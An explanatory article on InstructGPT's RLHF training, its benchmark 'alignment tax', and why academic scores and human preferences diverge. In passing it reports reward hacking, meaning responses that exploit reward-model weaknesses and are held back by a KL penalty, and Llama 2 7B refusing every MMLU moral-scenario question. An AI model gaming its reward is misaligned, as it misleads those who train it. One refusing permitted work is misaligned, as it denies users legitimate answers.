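objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_RL(z)]

E stands for an average, π_RL is the model in training, π_SFT is the supervised model it started from, and z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. Maximizing this objective trains the model to write responses that earn a high reward, while staying close to the supervised model's behaviour and still predicting ordinary text well.

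The middle term, the KL penalty, stops the model from drifting towards odd responses that score well only because of weaknesses in the reward model. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If a response is 148 times as probable as it was under the supervised model, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 5, so the penalty is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points of reward.

OpenAI trained one version with γ = 0, called PPO, and one with γ = 27.8, called PPO-ptx. Only PPO-ptx received updates on pretraining text during the third step. "InstructGPT" normally refers to this version. Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3.

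### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss of benchmark performance caused by training a model to behave as people want. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a simple difference:

tax = score of the pretrained model − score of the aligned model

The table shows few-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter versions. A negative tax means a gain in score. WSC is SuperGLUE's set of Winograd schemas, and SST tests whether a model can tell if a snippet from a film review is positive.

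| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | **69.9** |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | **35.9** | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.4 | **48.8** | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | **39.9** | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | **82.0** |
| WSC | **79.8** | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | **76.5** |
| SST | **94.4** | 93.6 | **94.4** | 93.8 |

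Plain PPO lowered scores the most on SQuAD 2.0, by 17.8 points. It did not lower the SST score, and it raised the RTE score by almost ten points. PPO-ptx, which adds updates on pretraining text, recovered most of the lost points. It still scored about two points below GPT-3 on DROP and three BLEU points below it on translation, but it scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, QuAC and RTE.

The RTE gain is probably smaller than it looks, because the test has only 277 items and the GPT-3 baseline is low. The largest GPT-3 model scored 61.4 in OpenAI's new tests, below both the 68.2 scored by the version with 6 billion parameters and the 69.0 reported for GPT-3 in its original paper.

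Scores on reading tests fell further when the prompt contained no examples. PPO-ptx scored 59.9 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 64.3 for GPT-3, and 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5. The supervised model scored about the same on DROP, at 15.8, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause of the loss. With examples, the supervised model scored slightly higher than GPT-3, so it could evidently still do the task. Much of its zero-shot loss probably came from the form of its answers.

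OpenAI's "zero-shot" prompts for SQuAD 2.0 could include solved questions about the same passage, and GPT-3's original team told Wei and colleagues that it had done this for both SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. Zero-shot scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

OpenAI also used ROUGE to score summaries of news articles (CNN/Daily Mail) and Reddit posts (TL;DR). The published results appear to contain an error, because all twelve scores for one dataset are identical to those for the other, to three decimal places. Somebody probably copied one row over the other. The scores rise slightly with training, from 0.196 for GPT-3 to 0.220 for PPO-ptx, but it is unclear which dataset they belong to.

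### Why not simply keep the model closer to its starting point?

A stronger KL penalty, which directly limits how far the model changes, worked less well than more training on web text. OpenAI tested the penalty on the version with 1.3 billion parameters, using GPT-3 as the reference model. Even with the penalty's coefficient, β, at 2, a hundred times the usual value, scores on SQuAD 2.0 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward on customers' prompts fell sharply. Setting γ, the weight on the web-text training, to 20 or more restored both scores and reduced the reward only slightly.

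This is probably because the penalty only compares the two models' responses to customers' prompts, and doesn't directly limit what the model does with a Wikipedia passage or a French sentence. The pretraining text contains much more of this kind of material, so training on it protects the relevant skills directly. The amount and timing of the pretraining data also seem to matter, because OpenAI started reinforcement learning from supervised models that had already trained on a mixture with 10% pretraining data, and scores still fell a lot with plain PPO.

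The protection was only partial. When OpenAI trained the small PPO-ptx model for twice as long as usual, its scores on DROP and SQuAD 2.0 started above GPT-3's and gradually fell slightly below them.

### Truthfulness

OpenAI also used four datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and bias, where it hoped training would improve the results. TruthfulQA has 817 questions meant to elicit common falsehoods, such as the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. The two main scores are the share of answers that are true and the share that are both true and informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. Language models trained for the task marked the answers for the scores below.

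OpenAI used three prompts: six questions with answers, an instruction, and the two combined. The instruction was to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The table shows the share of the largest models' answers that were both true and informative.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six solved questions | 0.25 | **0.75** | 0.69 |
| Instruction | 0.23 | 0.38 | **0.49** |
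| Both | 0.24 | **0.59** | 0.32 |

Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT gives true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The ratio depends heavily on the prompt, and is 2.7 with the first, 2.2 with the second and only 1.3 with the third.

Caution explains part of this. With the instruction alone, 88% of the PPO model's answers were true, but fewer than half of those were informative. But adding the instruction to the six questions also lowered PPO-ptx's share of true answers from 71% to 61%, which caution does not explain. PPO-ptx did worse than plain PPO with two of the three prompts. The web text that restored its reading scores may also have brought back some common falsehoods.

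### Toxicity and bias

RealToxicityPrompts asks the model to continue the beginning of a sentence, such as one about a team's suspension over hazing. OpenAI used 5,000 of the roughly 99,000 prompts and deliberately included a high share of toxic ones. Perspective API, an automatic service, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
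| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, training had no effect on toxicity. Training made the model better at following instructions, so PPO-ptx's output became either less toxic or more toxic, depending on the request.

The two bias datasets contain pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. In a Winogender pair, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has completed the repair. In a CrowS-Pairs example, the hard worker's name is Carl in one sentence and Jerome in the other. The tester converts the probabilities of the two sentences into shares p and 1 − p and calculates the entropy:

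H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 when the model gives both options equal probability and approaches 0 as the probability of one option approaches 100%. A split of 92% to 8% gives an H of about 0.4.

Without an instruction, PPO-ptx and GPT-3 had nearly the same entropy on Winogender (0.737 against 0.735) and CrowS-Pairs (0.413 against 0.410). With an instruction to be respectful, PPO-ptx had lower entropy than GPT-3 on both benchmarks (0.696 against 0.796, and 0.243 against 0.362), which indicates more bias by this measure.

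Entropy is a poor measure of stereotyping, however, because it does not depend on which sentence the model prefers. A model that always chose the less stereotyped sentence would score the same as one that always chose the stereotype. Even a preference for Carl over Jerome could reflect how common the names are in the training text. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the preferences and suggest that the tuned models are just more certain in general.

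### Does the tax shrink in larger models?

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reached a more optimistic conclusion than OpenAI. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) began with a method that needs no human ratings. They put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before every request. They also trained models to behave as if this prompt were present, which they call context distillation.

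On two Python coding tests, the prompt lowered the scores of smaller models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, the prompt and context distillation each slightly lowered accuracy at every model size. Changing the format of the LAMBADA items affected accuracy much more than either did.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic then tried RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They averaged accuracy over MMLU, LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, both parts of ARC, and TriviaQA. Small models lost a lot of accuracy. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved zero-shot and stayed level few-shot, which the team called an "alignment bonus". TriviaQA was the only one of these tests on which the large models did not improve. Unlike OpenAI, the team used neither human-written responses nor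 extra pretraining text.

Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are less likely to forget what they learned earlier, and they warn against drawing conclusions about large models from experiments on small ones. OpenAI's data do not show the same trend. The table shows how many few-shot points plain PPO lost compared with GPT-3 at the same size, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
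|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 10.8 | 10.0 | **17.8** |
| French to English | 9.7 | 5.5 | **13.3** |
| QuAC | 4.2 | 1.2 | **9.4** |
| DROP | 3.8 | 3.0 | **7.5** |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 | 0.6 | **3.2** |

Instruction tuning lowered the largest model's scores the most on all five tests. This contradicts a general rule that the drop disappears as models get larger, but the results cover only one final model per size, so chance or the training settings may have played a part.

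The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI's four largest losses in this table are on tests where the model writes its answer and loses credit if the wording or length differs from the expected answer. Most of Anthropic's tests are multiple choice, and TriviaQA, the exception among its results, requires a written answer. But HellaSwag is on both lists and its score fell slightly at OpenAI, so the training methods or data must have mattered too.

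### Comparing models under one procedure

Separate reports rarely use the same tests, so they are a weak basis for judging how instruction tuning changed scores. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind Stanford's HELM framework, counted 405 different datasets across 33 earlier evaluations. HELM tested 30 models, some base and some instruction-tuned, on 42 scenarios.

A common procedure removes differences in prompts and scoring, but isolating the effect of tuning requires comparing the base and tuned versions of the same model, since different models can also differ in size and pretraining data. *HELMET* (2024), an unrelated benchmark for long documents, makes this comparison and puts solved examples in the prompt so that base models can also follow the task. Instruction tuning generally improved scores on all the benchmark's task types. The tuned Llama 3.1 with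 8 billion parameters beat the base version with 70 billion on most of them.

### What do recent studies find?

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds that tuning lowers benchmark scores in some settings but not in others. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning caused severe drops on tests outside the training material, including MMLU, school mathematics and expert science questions. The paper's modified training method made the drops smaller.

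Another approach puts the alignment material into pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that this lowered average scores on seven tests, including ARC Easy, PIQA and MMLU, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The effect varied a good deal between tests, and a different order of the training data may account for some of it.

Reinforcement learning has produced better results. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared two models that received the same amount of training. Researchers replaced 5% of one model's training data with material intended to make it behave well.

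| Test | Comparison model | With alignment data |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 0.715 | **0.762** |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | **0.710** |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.234 | **0.305** |
| Following instructions | 0.164 | **0.176** |

This is good evidence that alignment data doesn't have to displace other skills. But the comparison is narrower than OpenAI's because it didn't include a base model. Both models had gone through reinforcement learning.

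The effect on factual recall is less settled. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research in which scores on factual tests fell steadily as RLHF pushed models towards higher rewards. In the paper's own experiments, however, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, beat their base versions at finding facts in a structured body of knowledge. Training may therefore make models worse at recalling some isolated facts but better at searching for others step by step.

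The tax can also differ sharply between tasks within one experiment. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Over eight runs, the average change was −0.55 on an extraction task, which was too small to detect, −3.52 on producing structured data in JSON, and −30.16 on a routing task, which was the worst affected in every run. The damage tended to be greater on tasks whose format differed more from that of the preference data. Including a task in those data was not enough to protect it, since the JSON task had 171 related training pairs and still got worse, while extraction had none and was almost unaffected.

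## Did people prefer the models that scored higher?

In OpenAI's experiments, people often did not prefer the models that scored higher. Ouyang and colleagues judged InstructGPT mainly by asking people to compare its output with that of other models, and used the public datasets as a secondary check. People clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and preferred even its smallest version, which scored far below GPT-3 on the benchmarks. Studies of summarisation found similar conflicts between people's choices and automatic scores.

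### How people compared the models

The test set has 3,196 prompts from roughly 1,800 customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. None of these customers' prompts were in the training data. The judges came from the team of about 40 contractors who had also produced the training data. For each prompt, a contractor did the following:

1. Read the prompt and work out what the customer probably wanted.
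2. Rate each model's output from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it makes up facts.
3. Rank all the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed.

Contractors were told to favor outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. In borderline cases, they were to choose the output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

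In the main result, contractors preferred the output of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of paired comparisons. This share is called the win rate.

GPT-3 is at a disadvantage here because a base model may not treat a prompt as a request. OpenAI therefore also tested it with a few-shot text before each prompt to get it to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a suitable text, and the team used the one that scored highest on its reward model. InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71 ± 4%, so better prompting made up only part of the difference.

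In one published example, the task was to write a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 instead wrote the next step of the recipe, baking the dish for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT also began with a baking instruction, but then listed the ingredients. It made up some of the quantities, but a shopper could still use the list.

InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on more specific measures. In tasks where the output should use only information from the prompt, such as summarisation, its output contained invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its API in January 2022, as it announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

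### Whose preferences were they?

The contractors had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, and they marked the intention as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. The study did not ask the customers themselves which output they would have chosen. The customers were not typical of the public, since OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts.

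InstructGPT might also have learned the tastes of these particular contractors, since its reward model was trained on their rankings and OpenAI used their ratings to choose the final models. To check this, OpenAI hired other contractors from the same agencies who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These new contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. OpenAI also trained reward models on the rankings of four-fifths of the contractors. These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for the contractors whose rankings they were trained on. So the preferences were not peculiar to a few individuals, but people hired by the same agencies to do the same job may still differ from customers.

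The original contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the new ones 77.3%. Agreement by chance would be about 50%. Suppose that two contractors judge a pair independently and each picks the more popular output with probability p. They then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 73% when p is about 0.84. Random disagreement of this kind pulls win rates towards 50%, so it cannot have produced a win rate of 85%. A bias that all the contractors shared would be a more serious problem, because it would raise both their agreement and the win rate.

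The prompts also favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier version of it. OpenAI repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. These often contain the beginning of a text instead of a request, such as a list headed "indie movie ideas" with two entries filled in. A base model can handle such a prompt by continuing it. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

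### The small model and the large one

In the study's best-known result, contractors preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The study compared the two by how often contractors preferred each model's output to that of the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations (SFT). The small InstructGPT model also had a higher win rate than GPT-3 with the few-shot text.

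The table compares the two models' scores on the eight public datasets that do not involve summarisation. The last column shows the scores of the small model's starting point, a GPT-3 model of the same size.

| Test | GPT-3 175B, zero-shot | InstructGPT 1.3B, zero-shot | GPT-3 175B, few-shot | InstructGPT 1.3B, few-shot | GPT-3 1.3B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | **78.1** | 55.2 | **79.1** | 55.9 | 55.0 |
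| WSC | **74.0** | 69.2 | **79.8** | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| RTE | **56.3** | 53.8 | **61.4** | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| SST | **89.8** | 81.2 | **94.4** | 83.8 | 84.2 |
| QuAC (F1) | **42.6** | 35.0 | **45.4** | 39.4 | 36.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | **64.3** | 45.5 | **69.8** | 58.3 | 58.9 |
| DROP (F1) | **27.5** | 14.7 | **35.3** | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| French to English (BLEU) | **38.9** | 25.8 | **39.9** | 27.7 | 31.4 |

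The small InstructGPT scored lower than the large GPT-3 in all sixteen comparisons, although people preferred the small model's output. Both RTE gaps and the zero-shot WSC gap could be due to chance because these tests are small, but most of the other gaps are far too large for that.

The small model did better on some benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, it gave more answers that were both true and informative with two of the three prompts, and as many with the third. Its ROUGE score for summaries was also slightly higher (0.214 against 0.196), though it is unclear which dataset the scores are for.

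The two models differ in both size and training. The last column of the table helps separate the effects. With examples in the prompt, the small InstructGPT scored within six points of the small GPT-3 on every test, higher on three and lower on five, so its low scores come mostly from its size. Contractors evidently cared more about the training than about a more than 100-fold difference in size, but we can't learn much about whether training itself lowers scores by comparing two models of such different sizes.

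To separate the effect of training from that of size, we have to compare models of the same size. Plain PPO, which trains without extra web text, lowered most of the largest model's few-shot scores, yet contractors clearly preferred the resulting model's output to GPT-3's. Training can thus move scores and preferences in opposite directions. Adding web text recovered most of the losses, including 18 points on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, but made little difference to the contractors' preferences on customers' prompts.

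Scores and preferences can also rise together. The version with web text beat GPT-3 on some of the tests, and contractors preferred it too. But these results come from a few training methods applied to one family of models, so they can't establish how closely scores and preferences correlate across models.

### Training on the benchmarks' own tasks

If the public datasets represented what users want, people should like the output of a model trained on them. OpenAI tested this by fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on the data behind FLAN and T0, the two models trained on collections of academic datasets with instructions. FLAN's collection has 1.2 million examples. T0's has 96 million, so OpenAI sampled about a million of them to keep the comparison fair. For each collection, OpenAI kept the version of the model that its own reward model scored highest, which should have helped both fine-tuned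 models on customers' prompts.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 version 79 ± 4%. The next table gives each model's win rate against the SFT model.

| Model (175 billion parameters) | Win rate against SFT |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | **73.4 ± 2%** |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN data | 29.8 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 data | 26.8 ± 2% |

The FLAN and T0 versions clearly lost to SFT, with win rates below 30%, though Ouyang and colleagues describe them as "slightly worse". SFT was trained on only about 13,000 demonstrations, with 16 passes through the data. Those demonstrations answered the right kinds of request, and the contractors preferred the results to those from training on about 900,000 academic examples. Most customers wanted something other than classification and question answering, the main tasks in the public datasets.

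Training on the academic data to do benchmark tasks from instructions still moved the model some way towards what people wanted. On the scale from 1 to 7, contractors rated both versions higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 given the few-shot text.

OpenAI did not publish benchmark scores for these two models, so the experiment doesn't compare scores with preferences directly. Google's original FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on most datasets, so a similar model based on GPT-3 would probably have done well too. OpenAI had trained SFT and InstructGPT on the same kind of requests it used in the test, so the ranking might have been reversed on questions from academic datasets.

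### Summaries of Reddit posts

Summarisation allows a closer comparison, because people can rate the same summaries that an automatic metric scores. The usual metric is ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to imitate reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which Reddit users had written for their own posts. They then trained some of the models further with a reward model based on contractors' choices between summaries. OpenAI later used the same method to train InstructGPT on a wider range of tasks.

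When contractors compared model summaries with the references, they preferred those from the feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time. This is a problem for ROUGE, which would give a perfect score to a copy of the reference even though contractors usually preferred the small model's summary.

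Length explains part of the preference. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted the results for length, the win rate against the references fell by about 5 points, but the larger feedback-trained model (6.7 billion parameters) still won about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the imitation model of the same size.

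The team also checked how often ROUGE picked the same summary as a contractor. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Two contractors agree | ROUGE agrees with a contractor | Reward model agrees with a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1.3B | 68.6% | 57.7% | **70.8%** |
| Imitation, 6.7B | **70.8%** | 56.9% | 69.7% |
| Feedback-trained, 6.7B | 60.4% | 49.9% | **62.3%** |

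On summaries from the feedback-trained model, ROUGE predicted contractors' preferences no better than chance. Contractors also agreed with each other less on these summaries, so they were probably harder to tell apart, but the reward model still did better than chance. In another test, the team generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Choosing from more summaries soon stopped improving quality as judged by the contractors, and the best result was well below the best from choosing with the reward model.

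A metric that can't identify the better of two summaries by one model may still rank different models correctly. ROUGE did this for news articles but not for Reddit posts, even with the same models. On Reddit posts, the feedback-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the imitation models, although people preferred their summaries. When the team had both kinds of model summarise news articles, without training them on news, the feedback-trained models had higher ROUGE scores and the contractors also preferred them.

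### Summaries of news articles

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found a much larger conflict. Its "GPT-3" was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned successor to the first InstructGPT models. The paper compared this model with T0 and with BRIO, a system fine-tuned on news summaries that held the record on the two standard datasets, CNN/DM and XSum. CNN/DM has summaries of three or four sentences, and XSum has one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

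For the human study, the researchers collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from the spring of 2022, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The researchers deliberately didn't define a good summary, and asked the readers to think of what they would like to see when browsing the web. The table shows the majority votes, followed by ROUGE scores on 500 older articles from each standard dataset.

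| Measure | BRIO | T0 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best summary, CNN | 36% | 8% | **58%** |
| Worst summary, CNN | 24% | 67% | **9%** |
| Best summary, BBC | 20% | 30% | **57%** |
| Worst summary, BBC | 56% | 29% | **15%** |
| ROUGE-L, CNN | **31.4** | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| ROUGE-L, XSum | **41.0** | 35.8 | 20.6 |

GPT-3, the model people preferred, has the lowest ROUGE score on both datasets. Earlier research had suggested that a gap of five ROUGE points or more usually reflects what people prefer, but BRIO outscores GPT-3 by about 7 points on one dataset and 20 on the other. The votes and the scores come from different articles, though Goyal and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of GPT-3's summaries between the new articles and the old ones.

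BRIO had learned to imitate the reference summaries, and T0 had trained on both datasets too. As far as the researchers knew, GPT-3 had not trained on either. Of the four datasets they ran the metrics on, Newsroom was the only one T0 had not trained on, and the only one on which GPT-3 got a higher ROUGE score than T0 (22.2 against 21.4). Much of a high score therefore seems to come from learning the style of a particular set of references.

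Readers often disagreed. All three chose GPT-3's summary as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one chose BRIO's for more than 60% of the CNN articles. GPT-3's summaries were also longer, which may have helped it, as length helped the models trained on Reddit posts. Its CNN summaries were about 68 words long, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0. BRIO was at a disadvantage on BBC articles. XSum's makers had used each article's first sentence as the reference summary and removed it from the text, so BRIO had learned to produce facts that were not in the article it was given. Readers who ranked it last often said its summaries contained false or misleading information.

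The references for CNN/DM, which are the highlights that news sites print beside an article, are weak as well. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, contractors rated the highlights 5.54 out of 7 on average and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Those sentences are about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for length. The team looked at 20 articles where the highlights had scored at least three points lower. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written as if the reader had seen the headline. In 10, they contained information not in the article.

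*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) used human ratings to compare ten models on the same two datasets and found that instruction tuning was the key to good summaries. It also concluded that poor references may make models look worse than they are. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites research in which high-quality references significantly improved ROUGE's agreement with human judgement, so it uses summaries written by large language models as references instead of the highlights.

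## Why do scores and preferences come apart?

People preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model that beat it on all eight academic tests in the comparison. The tests differ from ordinary use in at least four ways. Users ask for tasks that the tests don't include. They read the whole reply, while test scoring may use only one line or a few probabilities. They usually write requests without solved examples, and they care about qualities that an answer key leaves out. OpenAI's comparison didn't separate these differences, so it can't show how much each contributed, but later experiments isolate some of them.

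### Users ask for other things

OpenAI's contractors sorted customers' requests into ten categories. The tests in the last column are only the nearest match.

| Use | Share of requests | Nearest academic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new text | 45.6% | none |
| Questions without a source text | 12.4% | TriviaQA, Natural Questions |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | none |
| Chat | 8.4% | none |
| Rewriting, including translation | 6.6% | WMT |
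| Summarising | 4.2% | CNN/Daily Mail, TL;DR |
| Classification | 3.5% | SST, RTE |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% | SQuAD, DROP, QuAC |
| Extracting information | 1.9% | none |
| Other | 3.5% | – |

Writing new text and brainstorming make up about 57% of the user requests, and classification and question answering about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues give this mix as one reason why contractors preferred InstructGPT to the versions of GPT-3 trained on academic datasets. They also say that such datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those of real users. Academic datasets focus on classification and question answering because their designers chose tasks that a program can mark. OpenAI's example requests include one for a story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal, which a program can't easily mark.

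RLHF without extra web text lowered scores most on reading tests and translation. Questions about a given text made up only 2.6% of customers' requests. If InstructGPT had lost every comparison on such questions and won 85% of all the others, its overall win rate would still have been about 83%, within the margin of error of the published figure. A model can therefore get much worse at SQuAD without visibly changing an average over those requests.

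These requests did not come from the products that customers built with OpenAI's models. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a much larger study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers the general public's use of the chatbot from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers used software to classify a representative sample of conversations. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing account for nearly 80% of them, according to *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, a summary from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. Writing makes up 40% of work-related requests.

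The two sets of categories don't match exactly. Practical guidance, for example, covers both mathematics tutoring and brainstorming. Some of ChatGPT's use is still closer to the old datasets than most of the 2022 requests were, because information-seeking resembles using a search engine and Natural Questions consists of real search queries. But users often add personal context, and few want only a name or a date as an answer.

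Differences between benchmark tasks and users' tasks can reverse a ranking when training improves a model at some tasks and makes it worse at others, as instruction tuning did with GPT-3. If a model that was better at one task were better at all of them, a reading test would also rank models correctly for storytelling.

### The tester may not mark the reply that a user reads

When OpenAI ran the academic tests in 2022, it scored multiple-choice items by how likely the model found each option, so the model wrote nothing. On the other tests the model wrote an answer, but the software cut it off at the first line break.

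Such a cut would have removed every ingredient from InstructGPT's shopping list, described earlier, and left a baking instruction almost identical to GPT-3's.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's first-token probabilities and its written answer indicate different options. They gave six instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and told them to reply with a single letter. One method counted the option letter most likely to be the first token of the reply as the model's answer. The other let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify which option it had chosen.

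| Model | Questions with different choices | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

Scoring Mistral 7B v0.1 by its written answers and by its answer probabilities produced almost the same accuracy, but the two methods gave different answers on 15% of the questions. The accuracies were close because the questions it got right only in writing largely offset those it got right only by probability.

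The mismatch also changes how models compare. Llama 2 13B trails Mistral 7B v0.1 by 11 points when scored by first-token probability, but by about 4 points when scored by written answers. A developer who relied on the probabilities would underrate Llama 2, whose replies more often begin with something other than the chosen letter.

A model's first-token score can differ from the score of its written answers because a polite reply may begin with "Sure" rather than an option letter, or because the model refuses to answer. Llama 2 7B refused all of MMLU's questions on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero. The first-token method still produced a score, because it counts the option letter with the highest probability as the answer. It overstated the model's usefulness in that subject, although it understated it over the whole test.

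Wang and colleagues also used 414 survey questions about public issues, which have no correct answer. On these, Llama 2 7B's first-token choices and written answers disagreed in up to 66% of cases. When the researchers asked each question ten times with the options reordered, the written answers were more consistent than the first-token choices for five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up study, also found that written answers are more robust to changes in a question's wording or layout. The two methods were about equally robust only for a Mistral model, whose first-token probabilities and written answers matched.

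These studies cover only tests scored by comparing the probabilities of single answer letters. Most multiple-choice tests in the GPT-3 suite compare the probabilities of complete options instead. Wang and colleagues suspect a similar problem there but did not test it. The disagreement between the two methods was also much smaller for the largest Llama 2 model than for the smallest. Since both methods describe the same model, the results show how a score can misrepresent a reply, but not which replies people like.

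### Solved examples draw out what a plain request does not

GPT-3 often answered a request with more requests. When a prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When another prompt defined "serendipity" and told the model to use it in a sentence, GPT-3 wrote three new definitions, each followed by the same instruction. Fortune (2022) describes the same behavior in response to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old.

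Given a short program and a question about the purpose of one of its lists, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and chose none of them. It was continuing the text, as base models do, so this doesn't mean it was unable to answer. On repeated attempts, it answered the question about half the time. InstructGPT answered in full sentences, although its answer was not quite correct. OpenAI picked this prompt to illustrate the difference between the models, so the example doesn't show how common the behaviour was.

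Benchmark scores don't show how often a base model responds to a request with something other than an answer. Solved examples in the prompt indicate that an answer should come next, and likelihood scoring only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate answers. GPT-3 scores obtained in these ways measure what the model can do with a well-designed prompt, which is more than a user gets from typing a plain request.

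OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. It argued that this training was too small, compared with GPT-3's original training, to teach the model much that was new. The argument is plausible but indirect, because a small amount of data on the right task can also teach a model something new.

The win rates allow a rough estimate of how much prompting mattered. The formula behind OpenAI's reward model, turned around, converts a win rate into a difference in reward, d:

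d = log(win rate / (1 − win rate))

InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3, a d of 1.73. When GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, InstructGPT won 71%, a d of 0.90. The prompt therefore closed about half of the gap, and the remaining causes account for the other half, though a better prompt might have closed more.

### Users judge what the answer keys leave out

Besides the overall rating, contractors answered eleven yes-or-no questions about each output. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on four of them:

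- It more often attempted the task that the customer had set.
- It more often kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs.
- It made up information about half as often, as mentioned earlier.
- Its output was more often suitable for a customer assistant.

The other seven questions were about things such as violent content, harmful advice and moral judgements. These were too rare for a clear difference.

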